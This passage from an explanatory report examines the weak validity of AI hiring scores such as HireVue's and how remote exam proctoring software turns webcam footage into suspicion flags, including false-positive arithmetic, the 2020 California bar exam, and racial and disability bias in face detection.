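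A rough calculation suggests that software that reads facial expressions predicts job performance very weakly. Suppose the software's readings correlate 0.9 with actual expressions, expressions correlate 0.3 with emotions, as the meta-analyses found, emotion during an interview correlates 0.5 with a trait, and the trait correlates 0.3 with performance. Multiplying these gives a correlation of 0.04, which would explain less than 0.2% of the variation in performance between employees. Only the second number comes from measurements, and the others are guesses that could be too low. But even if the other three were perfect, the result would be no higher than 0.3.

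### What a correlation of 0.69 establishes

HireVue no longer relies on that chain, because its software now scores only candidates' words. Its best-known figure for those scores is a correlation of 0.69, which readers could easily mistake for proof that the scores predict job performance.

The glasses and bookshelves in BR's test cast doubt on the software's reliability, but there are other kinds of evidence about a score. Agreement with human raters means that the software scores an answer as trained people would. Prediction of job performance means that people with higher scores go on to do the job better. Incremental validity means that a new input, such as the face, improves that prediction beyond what the existing inputs achieve.

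A high value on one of these measures is little evidence of a high value on the others. Shoe size is extremely reliable, and two people with a ruler will agree on it almost exactly, but it won't help a call center choose its staff. Finding that shoe size adds no predictive value to an interview score also doesn't show whether the interview score itself predicts job performance.

HireVue's 0.69 measures agreement with the trained raters whose scores its models learned from. According to the company's *2025 Explainability Statement*, around 60 raters watched recorded answers and scored them on a five-level scale from "novice" to "expert", using written examples of behavior as a guide. Two or three people rated each answer. HireVue used a separate model for each of 19 competencies, such as adaptability and communication. Across 99,411 rated answers, the models' scores and the raters' had an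 average correlation of 0.69, so the two shared a little under half of their variation.

That is a good result for this kind of task, and HireVue says it tests its models on answers that were not used to train them, as it should. The figure may still somewhat overstate the models' accuracy, because the company re-scored or removed answers on which the expert raters differed widely, and those answers are probably hard for a model too.

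It is harder to say what the software's 0.69 correlation with expert ratings implies about job performance. If those ratings correlate 0.30 with later performance, the software's own correlation with performance could be anywhere from about −0.48 to 0.90. If the software also captures only what the raters noticed, the likely figure is 0.69 × 0.30, or about 0.21. That would be useful to an employer choosing among thousands of people, but it accounts for only about 4 percent of the variation in performance.

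HireVue adds that 0.69 equals or exceeds the values in published research. One of the two studies it cites for this is *Psychometric Properties of Automated Video Interview Competency Assessments* (Liff, Mondragon and colleagues, 2024). Four of the paper's five authors worked at HireVue, so it is not an independent benchmark. It did appear in the *Journal of Applied Psychology*, a leading journal in the field, and it is far better for company researchers to publish their methods than to keep them secret. Ten years after HireVue began selling automated scoring, Liff and colleagues blamed the lack of consensus about such scores on a shortage of published research.

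*HireVue's Assessment Science*, a company white paper by Leutner, Liff and colleagues (2021), treats prediction as a separate question, with its own section. An employer considering the product should ask for evidence of prediction in its own kind of job, since the agreement figure can't substitute for it.

Agreement with raters also doesn't show that the 19 scores measure 19 different things. In *The Construct Validity of Automated Written Interview Competency Assessments*, 117 people wrote answers to 12 questions about collaboration, communication, leadership and critical thinking, along with a neutral question. A language model scored the answers, and its scores for the different competencies were substantially correlated. The study was small and used a different system from HireVue's. But if the same is true of transcripts of spoken interviews, a recruiter who sees separate scores for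 teamwork and problem-solving may mostly be seeing how well the person talks.

### How much the face added

The most relevant evidence on predicting performance directly from facial movement came from HireVue. In Kahn (2021), *HireVue drops facial monitoring amid A.I. algorithm audit*, Zuloaga, the company's chief data scientist, said that nonverbal data contributed about 0.25 percent to a model's predictive power in most cases, and 4 percent for jobs with a lot of customer contact. Parker, the chief executive, said that given people's concerns about bias, "it wasn't worth the incremental value we might have been getting from it".

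The percentages are easiest to understand as relative increases in the model's existing predictive power. Statisticians often measure this power with R-squared, the share of the differences in performance that a model accounts for. HireVue did not say which measure it used, so the numbers below are only an illustration. If words alone gave an R-squared of 0.09, equivalent to a correlation of 0.30, a gain of 0.25 percent would raise it to 0.0902, and a gain of 4 percent would raise it to 0.0936, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.306.

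An employer would barely notice the gain from scoring applicants' faces as well as their words. Suppose it hires the top fifth of applicants by score, and salespeople typically differ from the average by about $50,000 a year in sales (one standard deviation). With words alone, the people it hires would on average sell about $21,000 a year more than people picked at random. Adding the face would raise that by about $26 per hire in most jobs and a little over $400 in customer-facing ones.

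Zuloaga may instead have meant percentage points of R-squared. In that case, the customer-facing model's R-squared would rise from 0.09 to 0.13, a gain of about $4,200 per hire that few sales managers would give up. Parker's remark that the gain wasn't worth the concern better fits the reading with the smaller gain. The published figures, which come from HireVue's internal research, don't settle which reading is right. HireVue had reason to present the loss of the feature as minor, but in doing so it admitted that something it had sold to employers for years had been nearly useless in most jobs.

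The type of job explains the 4 percent figure. Zuloaga told SHRM that facial movements correlated with performance in certain customer-facing roles, "where smiling might be important". Smiling is part of a hotel receptionist's job, so the software was measuring a small sample of the work itself and did not need to infer happiness or friendliness. This is the best case for facial analysis, but a person watching the video could see the same thing.

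How much facial analysis adds also depends on how well the model can already predict performance from a candidate's words. HireVue told SHRM that advances in language processing had made the words more predictive, so the visual analysis no longer added much. Facial analysis might have added more to a cruder model that only counted filler words. The 0.25 percent figure therefore describes HireVue's models around 2020 and is less informative about what the company was selling in 2015.

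The overlap between words and faces also explains how the face could make up 10 to 30 percent of an applicant's score yet add almost nothing to the prediction. If applicants' words correlate 0.30 with performance, and their facial movements correlate 0.6 with their words but are otherwise unrelated to performance, the face alone would correlate 0.18 with performance. An analyst might find that promising, but once the model has the words, the face adds no information about performance.

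A model fitted to a limited number of employees can still give weight to the face, because many fitting methods spread weight across overlapping inputs. If words make up 70 percent of the score and the face 30 percent, the score's correlation with performance is 0.29, compared with 0.30 for words alone. An employer would not notice that difference even across thousands of applicants.

The face score might make a large difference to an individual applicant. For example, an applicant whose words score one standard deviation above average is ahead of 84 percent of applicants. If her face scores one and a half standard deviations below average, perhaps because she has partial facial paralysis or dislikes cameras, her combined score puts her ahead of only about 61 percent. With HireVue's later default colors, she would drop from green to yellow, and the employer would get no better prediction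 in return. This is the strongest argument against using the face in these models, and it holds whether or not facial expressions are universal.

Evidence about the voice is thinner. SHRM quoted Merve Hickok, a lecturer on AI ethics and former human resources executive, as calling it a flawed assumption that intonation or word choice had any credible causal link with success at work. Her criticism goes too far for word choice, since interviews are meant to assess what candidates say. It is more persuasive for tone, which HireVue has since stopped scoring.

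### Compared with a human interviewer

Any judgment of the software should consider what it replaced. Kahn compared it with the view of Malcolm Gladwell, a journalist who describes himself as close to a hiring nihilist. Gladwell believes people are so bad at predicting who will do a job well that hiring is essentially arbitrary, and says he has chosen assistants and accountants on that basis. Few employers would go that far, but Liff and colleagues note that the reliability and validity of interviews can vary substantially.

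HireVue's complaint that human interviewers are inconsistent is fair. The same person may rate an applicant differently in the morning and at the end of a long day. Unstructured interviews make this worse because the interviewer asks whatever comes to mind, so applicants may face different questions. Human bias can also be hard to detect in any one decision. Hickman, whose research found mixed support for automated scoring, said in Virginia Tech's *AI algorithms can add objectivity in assessing job applicants* that automatically scored interviews were potentially an objective and consistent way to evaluate candidates.

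A model's consistency can also do harm, because any bias it has affects everyone who applies to the companies using it, not just the people one interviewer meets. HireVue says that its scores lack the unconscious biases of expert interviewers, but a model trained on raters' scores or performance reviews can pick up any prejudice the evaluators share.

Most of the benefits of automated interviews don't require automation. Asking every applicant the same questions and scoring each answer against written descriptions of good and bad ones makes human interviews more consistent too. HireVue's trained raters used this method, and the company treated their judgments as the correct answers when it measured its software. Its claim to do better than human interviewers therefore applies only to ordinary, untrained ones. Compared with trained interviewers using a good rating scale, the software's advantages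 are speed and cost.

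## How exam software turned webcam footage into a flag

Exam software had to find the moments in an hour or more of webcam footage that an instructor might want to look at, rather than predict how anyone would do at work. Proctorio's 2021 letter to US senators is one of the fullest public accounts of how this worked, and universities' guides for instructors supply much of the rest. A student taking a one-hour final that year with most of Proctorio's options switched on had to get through several checks before seeing a question.

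### Before the first question

The software tested the webcam, microphone and lighting, and checked the computer for signs that someone else might be taking the exam. Then it tried to detect a face. After three failed attempts, a live chat opened with a Proctorio support agent, who could override the software. Proctorio said the average wait in 2020 was about 12 seconds. It blamed most failures on lighting or camera angle, but studies covered in *The Rise of Artificial Intelligence in Educational Measurement* (2024) also found racial bias in face detection.

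The student then held a photo ID up to the camera. Normally the software captured the card, and the instructor could compare it with the student's face later. For an extra fee, a Proctorio employee made the comparison before the exam began. ExamSoft, whose software proctored the California bar exam, automated this step with face matching. According to its help page *Exam Integrity*, the software compared a photo from exam day with an earlier one. By default, a mismatch did not keep anyone out, and ExamSoft listed poor lighting, masks and impostors among the possible causes. According to Examity's *Flag System*, Examity compared the rhythm of a student's typing with a recording made when the student set up a profile.

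Instructors could also require a room scan, in which the student turned the webcam 360 degrees to show the desk and the rest of the room. A federal judge in Ohio later found one such scan of a student's bedroom unconstitutional. Proctorio offered a version called Intelligent Scan, which made students scan again during the exam as their suspicion level rose, according to Taft College's *Proctorio Guide to Settings* (2020). Proctorio (2020) acknowledged in a public FAQ that the clock kept running during these scans, though it expected instructors to allow extra time. A rising suspicion level could therefore interrupt a student before any instructor had looked at the footage.

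Finally, the software locked down the browser. Depending on the settings, it forced the exam into full screen, allowed only one monitor, and blocked new tabs, printing, and copying and pasting. Lockdown is the least contentious part of these products because it restricts the computer and doesn't assess the person. Respondus sells it as a separate program, LockDown Browser, which instructors can use without webcam monitoring.

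### During the exam

Proctorio recorded the whole session and marked the points where the student's head movement suggested they were reading something away from the screen, or where it found no face or two faces. It also analyzed the audio for signs that someone off camera was supplying answers, and listed every web page the student visited. The company said it tracked "keystroke anomalies" to check that the student was still at the computer, but did not identify people by their typing.

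Whether Proctorio tracked students' eyes is harder to establish. In the 2020 FAQ, the company wrote that "Proctorio does not track eye movements." Five months later, in a guide for exam administrators, Proctorio (2021) wrote that it would automatically analyze the video "for head & eye movements." It called this "facial-recognition," a technology it had just told the senators it did not use. In its letter to them, it had used the term "gaze detection" instead. The company may have meant only that it did not follow the eyeballs closely, but the FAQ would have misled a student who read it.

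ExamSoft's software looked for phones, earbuds and unusual hand movements. According to the University of Florida's *Honorlock AI Flags and Proctor Alerts*, Honorlock could detect phrases such as "Hey Siri" and save a transcript of what the student said, and it also flagged right-clicking.

Most of these checks need a threshold, because people constantly move, make noise and drift out of the picture. ProctorU's *AI Events* gives some of the company's thresholds. A second face had to stay in view for more than three seconds, so a housemate crossing the room quickly might not count. The software compared sound with a baseline measured during the pre-exam checks. It logged an "Outside Materials" event when it detected movement, lost the face and the student submitted an answer, all within 15 seconds. Someone who bends down to pick up a pen and then clicks on an answer would fit that description.

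A person wrote these rules and could explain them. Vendors can also train software on thousands of videos to recognize head and eye movements that seem to accompany suspicious behavior, as *Good proctor or "Big Brother"?* (2020) describes. Such software depends on somebody's opinion of which examples were suspicious, just as a hiring model can depend on interviewers' ratings.

### From events to a suspicion score

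An hour of video can produce dozens of events, and a course may have hundreds of students. Vendors therefore gave each session a rating so that instructors could review the worst-rated sessions first.

Proctorio gave each exam session a suspicion level, expressed as a percentage. The software checked each webcam image for behavior such as looking away, and the instructor set a weight for each behavior. The software then combined the suspicious images with any unusual behavior across the exam as a whole. Brigham Young University's *Proctorio FAQ* listed the cutoffs for faculty. A session was red if at least 60 percent of its frames contained something abnormal, and yellow from 35 to 59 percent. In our student's one-hour exam, red would mean at least 36 minutes and yellow at least 21. A student who spent half the hour looking down at scratch paper could easily end up yellow if the software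 counted that as looking away. The percentage reflects how much of the exam looked unusual and is a poor measure of how serious any one moment was.

Temple University's *Proctorio Best Practices and Recommended Settings* (2021) tells instructors that Proctorio's "abnormalities" are statistically significant differences between one student's behavior and the rest of the class's, but it gives no cutoff. Suppose the software flagged anyone more than two standard deviations above the class average for looking away. If that behavior followed a bell curve, the software would flag four or five students in a class of 200 even if no one cheated.

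The method is even weaker in small classes. Proctorio required only four exam attempts, so the software could judge a student against just three others. Another comparison, "Exam Collusion," highlighted students who took the exam at the same time on the same network. That would catch friends working together, but also roommates working separately.

Respondus gave each session a Review Priority of low, medium or high, based on weighted flags. The flagged events included internet interruptions, bad lighting and a disconnected webcam, so a student with a poor connection could attract attention for reasons unrelated to behavior. ExamSoft's wording went furthest, with an overall rating that described the "likelihood" of an integrity breach, up to "very high". A true likelihood would depend on how common cheating is and how often honest students do the things that get flagged, and ExamSoft's help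 page gives no sign that the software took either into account.

### What the instructor could change

Instructors chose what to record and what to lock down, and Temple University warned them that they could not change the recording options once the first student had started. But they could change the weights at any time, even after the exam, and the software would recalculate everyone's suspicion level. Taft College's *Reviewing Exams with Proctorio* (2020) notes that moving from "Lenient" to "Moderate" raised students' levels. Respondus later added a similar feature that lets instructors switch between "Strict," "Standard" and "Relaxed" sensitivity levels after the exam, which immediately re-ranks the class.

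If an instructor allowed scratch paper and later noticed that the software was flagging everyone who used it, correcting the setting would be fairer than leaving it. But changing the settings can also move a student's rating from green to yellow with no new evidence, much as the color of a HireVue score depended on where the employer had set the boundaries. A student accused because of a suspicion level would need to know the settings behind it.

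Proctorio says in an undated blog post, *Where Machines Assist, Humans Decide*, that the suspicion level is zero by default, so nobody is flagged unless an administrator changes the settings. The customer technically makes that choice, but few instructors probably designed their own weights. Temple recommended the ready-made settings and discouraged custom ones until instructors had some experience. Taft told its instructors to pick "Moderate" and suggested leaving most of the weights alone. In practice, Proctorio's presets determined much of what counted as suspicious.

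Setting a characteristic's weight to zero did not necessarily stop the software from measuring it either. According to Temple, the software calculated each characteristic for every image whether or not the instructor had enabled it. To limit what it collected, instructors had to turn off the recording. Some preferred to use less of the automation. One respondent to the survey in *Educators' Perspectives of Using (or Not Using) Online Exam Proctoring* left Respondus's missing-face warnings off and watched the recordings afterwards for serious violations.

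### Who looked at the flags

Vendors sold three arrangements, and most large vendors sold more than one. A person could watch the exam live, the vendor's staff could review the flags or recording afterwards, or the flags could go straight to the instructor.

ProctorU specialized in live proctoring. In its letter to the senators, ProctorU (2020) said that trained people conducted nearly 95 percent of its sessions, with software alerting them to voices, repeated glances in one direction or a student leaving. The company compared the software to a smoke detector, because a person still has to check whether there is a fire or just burnt toast. Unlike someone reviewing a recording, a live proctor can ask the student what is going on. ProctorU also said that a reminder, such as to put away a phone, often prevented a violation.

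The drawbacks of live proctoring are that a stranger watches the student at home and may be watching many other people too. On its sales page *Live Pop-In*, Honorlock claims that traditional live proctoring makes one person watch 12 screens at once. Honorlock is criticizing its competitors, so the number may not be typical. It offers a compromise in which software watches everyone and alerts a proctor, who checks the context and opens a chat with the student only if necessary. Proctorio sold a similar service, but only a small share of its customers bought it.

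ExamSoft and Examity relied on staff who checked sessions afterwards. According to ExamSoft's *Proctoring Process for Exam-Takers* (2021), software marked possible anomalies on the recording, a human proctor separately reviewed it and added marks and notes, and the institution's own reviewers decided whether anything deserved investigation. Examity had an audit team review each session again and change the flags if necessary, except in its "Automated Standard" service. ProctorU adopted human review for all its remaining services when it dropped software-only proctoring in 2021.

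Sending flags straight to the instructor was the cheapest arrangement to run at scale. It was Proctorio's main business, and it is how Respondus Monitor works. ExamSoft also sold a version with no human proctors. Proctorio argued that this protected privacy because it kept the exam between the student and the instructor. That is a fair answer to worries about strangers watching, but it leaves one person to do all the checking. In *Tips for A.I.-Assisted Exam Integrity Reviews*, ExamSoft told institutions to look at the report for every exam taker and to watch the first few minutes of video to learn what was normal for that student. Few instructors had time for this. According to EFF, a University of Iowa audit found that only 14 percent of faculty members were analyzing the results they received from Proctorio.

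### What a flag records

A flag for looking away records only the glance, so someone has to infer that the student was reading. Even if the student was reading, whether it was cheating depends on the exam's rules, which the instructor knows but which are largely unavailable to the software. ExamSoft gave both an innocent and a guilty explanation for most of its flags. For example, a student flagged as "missing" might have left the room or be wearing a scarf.

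Even the term "false positive" can refer to different steps in this reasoning. Respondus uses it for a student the software marks as missing although their face is clearly visible. By that standard, the software is correct to flag a parent who leaves the frame to help a crying child. To most students, a false positive is an honest person placed under suspicion, and better face detection would not prevent that in the parent's case.

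Vendors consistently said that the final judgment belonged to the customer. Respondus tells instructors that "Flags aren't cheating." Proctorio told the senators that its software could not make inaccurate determinations about cheating because it made no determinations. No program filed a misconduct charge, but the software can still be wrong. It can report a missing face when the student is sitting there, or put an honest student at the top of a list headed "suspicion."

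Flag labels often implied more than the disclaimers allowed. Examity described its red flags to customers as "Cheating Detected," while telling them that they alone were responsible for deciding whether cheating had occurred. ProctorU's "Outside Materials" event recorded movement, the loss of the test-taker's face from view and an answer, but did not record any materials. Austin Peay State University's *AI Requests & Flags* lists "Confirmed Academic Dishonesty" as the top risk level for Honorlock's live proctors, and that level includes obstructing the webcam. Yet the University of Missouri System told students taking Honorlock exams that the instructor or exam administrator always decided whether a student had been dishonest.

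Biometric Update reported in 2017 that ProctorU's reviewers would "confirm breaches of academic integrity" so that instructors did not have to. Three years later the company told the senators that its proctors reported violations but did not decide whether they merited consequences. Both statements can be accurate, but a trained reviewer who confirms a breach has already made most of the instructor's decision. EFF accused the companies of advertising that they could detect cheating and then blaming schools when the flags were wrong.

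The flags also affected students nobody thought had cheated. The University of Iowa drafted a letter for instructors to send to students whose high suspicion level had an innocent explanation. It said the instructor did not believe there had been misconduct, then asked the student to focus on the monitor next time. The National Association of Parliamentarians' *ExamSoft Integrity Guidelines* (2023) turned the software's list of flags into rules, instructing exam takers not to read questions aloud, write on scratch paper or "look around the room too much," although some of these are ordinary ways of thinking through a question.

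Usually only the student knew why they had looked away, but Examity did not show students their flags during or after the exam, and ExamSoft also kept its results from exam takers. The University of Iowa's pharmacy college did let students explain themselves early. In *What is a Flag?*, it warned them that a bathroom break would produce a flag and asked them to note the time and file an incident report after the exam.

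## How often the flags were wrong, and for whom

An instructor who opens a flagged exam session needs to know how likely it is that the student cheated. That depends partly on the base rate, the share of all exam takers who really cheat. It also depends on the software's detection rate, the share of cheats it flags, and on its false-positive rate, the share of honest people it flags. If these are *b*, *d* and *f*, then

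share of flagged people who cheated = *bd* / (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

The top of the fraction is the cheats the software flags, and the bottom adds the honest people it flags.

If 1,000 people take an exam and 20 of them cheat, software that flags 80 percent of cheats and 10 percent of honest people would flag 16 cheats and 98 honest people. Only 16 of the 114 flagged people, or about 14 percent, would have cheated.

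Better detection would hardly help, because nearly all the errors come from the much larger honest group. If the software caught all 20 cheats, the share of flagged students who had cheated would rise only to 17 percent. Cutting the false-positive rate to 1 percent would raise it to 62 percent. Even at 14 percent, a flagged student is seven times as likely to have cheated as one picked at random, which is a reason to watch the recording but a very poor reason to accuse anyone.

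If cheating is common, most flags are right. If 300 of the 1,000 cheated, the same software would flag 240 cheats and 70 honest people, so 77 percent of its flags would be right. Newton and Essex's review of surveys found that the share of students who admitted cheating in online exams rose from 29.9 percent before the pandemic to 54.7 percent during it, according to *What exam scores can and cannot prove about unauthorized AI assistance* (2026). But a student who admits to having cheated in online exams did not necessarily cheat in any particular one.

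Proctoring can also lower the base rate by deterring cheating, and the more it deters, the larger the share of its flags that are wrong. If 300 of the 1,000 would cheat unwatched but only 20 would with the webcam on, proctoring has worked very well, but 86 percent of its flags are wrong.

### The California bar exam

California first held its bar exam, the licensing exam for lawyers, online in October 2020, using ExamSoft. The ABA Journal's *Thousands of California bar exam takers have video files flagged for review* reported that 8,920 people took it online and 3,190 of them, nearly 36 percent, had their videos flagged. After reviewing the footage, the State Bar notified 429 people that it was investigating them. Bloomberg Tax's *California Bar Exam Pass Rate Spikes in First-Ever Online Test* (2021) reported that the State Bar eventually affirmed 47 violations, about 1.5 percent of the people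 flagged.

EFF counted the other 98 percent as false flags. That is fair from the examinees' point of view, since they had come under suspicion and the State Bar upheld no violation against them. The figure is harder to interpret as a measure of the software. The 47 included people who had left the camera's view, kept an electronic device nearby or had food and drink in the exam area, so the share of flags that led to proven cheating may have been even lower than 1.5 percent. But some of the people the bar cleared may have cheated without leaving evidence on the video.

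The software's detection rate is unknown because the published figures don't cover violations in the 5,730 recordings that drew no flag. Picking 3,190 recordings at random would be expected to find about 36 percent of the violators, so the flags were useful only if they found more than that. Some of the flags may not have come from the software, because ExamSoft's human proctors also marked recordings.

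The false-positive rate is easier to estimate. If the 47 were the only violators, 3,143 of the other 8,873 people were flagged, or 35 percent. A much lower error rate in each section could produce that total, because the exam lasted nine and a half hours in sections of 60 to 90 minutes. If there were eight sections, each with an independent 5.4 percent chance of flagging an honest person, 36 percent of honest people would be flagged at least once. The chances probably weren't independent, since someone who is restless in one section is likely to be restless in others, but long exams still produce more false flags than short ones.

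Amy Nuñez, the State Bar's director of admissions, said that more than 3,000 flags was "not alarming" given the number of applicants. That is reasonable if a flag only means that someone should watch the video. But the bar sent the 429 notices after people had watched the videos, and only 11 percent ended in an affirmed violation. The bar told the ABA Journal that a notice was not a finding. Recipients still had to answer it, and they worried they would have to report it to the officials who judge lawyers' character.

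Bloomberg Tax's *Cheating Scandal Aside, New Remote Bar Looks a Lot Like Old One* (2021) describes a woman whose notice said her eyes may have been out of view for a long period. Her lawyer, Erin Joyce, also represented a man whom the software marked "not present" during exams he completed. The bar later cleared him. ExamSoft said this seemed "highly irregular", because its customers' staff review each file before deciding anything.

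New York used ExamSoft for 5,150 remote bar exams the same month and investigated 13 candidates, about one in 400, compared with about one in 21 in California. Neither New York's examiners nor ExamSoft would say how many people the software had flagged there. A 19-fold difference in cheating between the two states is unlikely, so much of the gap probably came from their different rules and reviewers.

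### Cheats the software missed

To measure how many cheats go undetected, researchers need an exam in which they know who cheated. Such tests are rare, and *The Rise of Artificial Intelligence in Educational Measurement* found little peer-reviewed evidence on how well remote proctoring catches cheating. Bergmans, Bouali and colleagues ran one at the University of Twente in the Netherlands, described in *On the Efficacy of Online Proctoring using Proctorio* (2021). Thirty computer science students were paid to take a test modeled on a first-year exam they had already taken. The researchers told six of them to cheat in any way they could think of, and five to take the test honestly but act nervous by moving, looking around or muttering more than usual. The other 19 behaved as they would in a real exam.

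Proctorio flagged none of the six cheats. Staff who did not know the students' roles then reviewed the recordings. They caught one cheat, who had been locked out several times while trying to switch screens, and wrongly suspected one honest student.

Three of the cheaters ran the exam inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer within the real one, so they could search the web outside it. Two got help through audio calls, and one used paper notes and a phone. The software detected the odd screen sizes that the virtual machines produced, but it also detected them among many honest students. The reviewers found that laptop cameras showed nothing below the chest and that room scans were often blurry. They also found watching whole recordings so boring that they all switched to clicking on the moments Proctorio had highlighted.

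Proctorio did not flag any honest students either, not even the nervous ones, because on the default settings nobody reached 60, the suspicion level at which a session turns red. Bergmans and colleagues therefore also ranked the students by suspicion level and looked at the top 20 percent, the group that another Dutch university recommended always reviewing by hand. That group included one of the six cheats. Even when they used their knowledge of who had cheated to adjust the settings for each cheat individually, they could not get three of the six into the top 20 percent.

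Six cheating students are too few to estimate the detection rate precisely, but enough to rule out a high rate for this kind of cheating. If each were an independent test, software that caught 80 percent of cheating students would miss all six about once in 16,000 tries, and software that caught 39 percent would do so about once in 20. But the six could compare plans and chose similar methods, so the tests were not really independent and the true uncertainty is larger. The evidence on honest students is weaker still. Software with a 10 percent false-positive rate would flag none of the 24 about 8 percent of the time.

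The cheats in this test were also unusually skilled and risked nothing by being caught. Real cheats might have been more nervous and easier to spot, and fewer could have set up a virtual machine. But the researchers had asked for technical methods because an earlier, informal test had shown that Proctorio could hardly detect ordinary cheat sheets, which anyone can use.

David Lux, a Proctorio spokesperson, referred Motherboard to three other studies with larger samples from several disciplines. Motherboard pointed out that none was a controlled experiment. The studies used surveys or statistical models to estimate cheating and student attitudes, so they could not show whether the software caught cheats.

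A newer test suggests that other forms of supervision have the same problem. According to Caveon's *Secret Shopper Data* (2026), undercover test takers completed more than 90 percent of their scripted cheating and theft tasks without proctors noticing, both online and in person. When proctors did notice, they usually gave a verbal warning and let the test continue. Caveon sells exam security and used the result to argue against relying on proctors, so it had an interest in a high number. Still, critics who compare exam software with a well-supervised hall may overestimate how much cheating proctors in a hall notice.

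### Whose faces the software lost

If exam software detects some people's faces less reliably than others', it will flag those people more often for a missing face, even when everyone behaves the same way.

For *Racial, skin tone, and sex disparities in automated proctoring software* (2022), Yoder-Himes and colleagues collected Respondus Monitor's reports on real exams taken by 357 students in four large science courses at the University of Louisville in fall 2020. They sorted the students into three groups by skin tone, using photos from the start of the exam.

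| Average per student | Darker skin (41) | Medium (187) | Lighter skin (129) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags | 6.07 | 1.91 | 1.19 |
| "Missing from frame" flags | 4.79 | 1.39 | 0.83 |
| Share of exam time flagged | 7.6% | 3.3% | 1.6% |
| Share of exam time with face detected | 78% | 87% | 92% |

Most of the extra flags for darker-skinned students were for a missing face. These students were also significantly more likely to get a medium or high Review Priority. Men and women did not differ on most measures, but women with darker skin got 5.6 times as many flags as women with lighter skin.

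The researchers watched the 298 videos still available to check whether differences in behavior could explain the gap. They found no significant differences by skin tone, race or sex in noise, leaving the frame or possible cheating. Students with darker and medium skin were somewhat more often lit from behind or from the side, which may explain part of the gap. Internet interruptions were slightly more common among darker-skinned students, but rare overall.

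The videos also allow a rough check on the base-rate arithmetic. The researchers saw possible cheating in 12 of the 298 videos, and Respondus had given eight of them a low priority. In the full group, 18 percent of students got a medium or high priority. If the same rate held for the 298 videos, about 54 were rated medium or high, and only four of those, about 7 percent, showed possible cheating. These figures include only cheating that a webcam could record.

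The sample has only 41 darker-skinned students, all from one university, so a few people with dozens of flags can raise the group's average. The study also did not track what instructors did with the reports. According to a university report, instructors never relied mainly on the software to identify the cheating cases they reported, and used it as supporting evidence in three. But instructors told the researchers that many of them relied on the software and rarely reported the cases.

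Respondus says it systematically tests its algorithms for fairness by age, gender, skin tone and other factors, and it has published a white paper on its face detection. The product has also changed since 2020. Baylor University's *Enhanced Flagging for Respondus Monitor* relays the claim that the software can now detect faces in very dark rooms. If so, the gap may have narrowed, but confirming that would require repeating the Louisville study on the newer version.

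Lucy Satheesan, a software researcher and college student, found files in the code of Proctorio's browser extension with the same names as face-detection models from OpenCV, a free software library. Motherboard's *Proctorio Is Using Racist Algorithms to Detect Faces* reported in 2021 that Proctorio's models and OpenCV's performed identically on the same faces, and that a security researcher had reproduced the analysis. Satheesan ran the models on nearly 11,000 faces from FairFace, a public image collection with racial labels. They failed to detect a face in 57 percent of images labeled Black, and in 41 percent of those labeled Middle Eastern, 40 percent white, 37 percent East Asian, 35 percent Southeast Asian or Indian, and 33 percent Latino.

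Proctorio answered in *Setting the Record Straight* that FairFace was the wrong test. The collection includes children, cartoons, photos of photos and people hiding their faces, and none of the images came from a webcam. The company also said that Satheesan and a coauthor had since called the blog post flawed. The objection to the images is a good reason to doubt the absolute numbers, because software that failed to detect 40 percent of white students sitting at their desks would have been unusable. It is a weaker answer to the 17-point gap between Black and white faces, unless the Black faces in the collection were in harder pictures.

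In October 2023 the Dutch broadcaster RTL Nieuws ran its own test and also found that Proctorio detected Black faces worst. Three academics who saw the results agreed, according to PONT Data&Privacy's *RTL News* (2023). Proctorio again objected that none of the test images came from a webcam, and added in its *Response to RTL Nieuws* that poor lighting, glare from glasses and cheap cameras can make face detection fail for anyone. That same month, a Dutch human rights body cleared a university of discriminating against Robin Pocornie, a Black student who had complained about the software.

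Proctorio's best evidence is an outside audit that it says found no significant bias. The company told US senators that it had hired BABL AI, an AI ethics consultancy, to work on its face detection, according to Diverse: Issues In Higher Education. Proctorio says it shares its audits with current and prospective customers, but it would not give RTL Nieuws the report. An audit on realistic webcam footage would be better evidence than a test on FairFace, but students can't evaluate Proctorio's audit without seeing the report.

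Face matching fails differently, by deciding that a genuine student is someone else. Areeb Khan, a law student with dark skin, tried to sign in to a practice bar exam on ExamSoft's program, Examplify. The program attributed the failure to poor lighting, but it could not identify his face even in his bathroom, the brightest room in his apartment, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Online exams raise concerns of racial bias in facial recognition*.

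Examplify used a free face-matching model called face-api.js. On four research collections of photos, the model failed to match two pictures of the same person about 11 percent of the time on average. The racial gap varied by collection. In one, the model rejected 20 percent of genuine pairs for Black people and 13 percent for white people. In another, the figures were 23 and 22 percent, and in a third they were about 1 percent or less for both. A vendor could find bias or none depending on which photos it chose. The model also accepted an impostor's photo about a fifth of the time in two of the collections.

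### Tics, eye conditions and crowded homes

There is much less measurement of how the software treats disabled students. *Good proctor or "Big Brother"?* argued that it may flag people with disabilities or neuro-atypical features for behavior that is normal for them. Nystagmus, for example, makes the eyes move involuntarily, and a motor tic can turn the head dozens of times an hour. Because Proctorio compared students with their classmates, a student with either condition could stand out without cheating. Loosening the settings for everyone would not change how that student ranked against the class.

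EFF also pointed to stimming, the repetitive movements that many autistic people make, and to exam takers with diabetes. Some people with diabetes had faced restrictions on food and insulin during ExamSoft exams and had heard that a flag was unavoidable. In California, food in the exam area could be a violation, so the software might correctly flag a medically necessary snack.

ProctorU told the senators that its trained proctors could distinguish behavior related to disabilities from attempts to get around the rules, but EFF noted that the company had not explained the training. Proctorio said it had not verified any case in which its monitoring was less accurate because of a student's skin tone, gender, hairstyle or religious dress. That claim covers only complaints Proctorio investigated, and students who never learn they were flagged can't complain about it.

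*Surveillance and Disability in Online Proctored Exams* (2025) draws on students' own perspectives, which can reveal problems that vendors have missed. Estimating how much more often the software flags disabled students would require a comparison like the one at Louisville. Universities would have to link exam reports with disability records, which many would understandably hesitate to do.

Students who live in crowded homes have similar trouble with flags for sound and second faces. Indiana University's *Proctoring and Equity* noted that many students have only a small space of their own, while instructors often have a home office. In the Twente experiment, outside noise triggered many flags for some students. The Louisville researchers heard noise in more than 10 percent of videos but found no difference by skin tone, race or sex. They had no data on family income or household size, which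 would be more relevant.

The University of Denver's *Inclusive Use of Proctoring Technology* warned that Respondus's face detection was likely to misread students with basic webcams, students of color, and students who move to concentrate. A student in two or three of these groups would probably be flagged for each reason, and an instructor could easily mistake the higher total for stronger evidence of cheating.

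A single flag can have serious consequences. The law review article *AI Proctoring* (2023) describes a student, Dana Jo, whom the software flagged after she read a question aloud during an online exam. The resulting academic infraction threatened the scholarship that paid for her food and rent. The school eventually expunged the infraction, but only after she contacted both the administration and the vendor herself.

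### Whether reviewers catch the false flags

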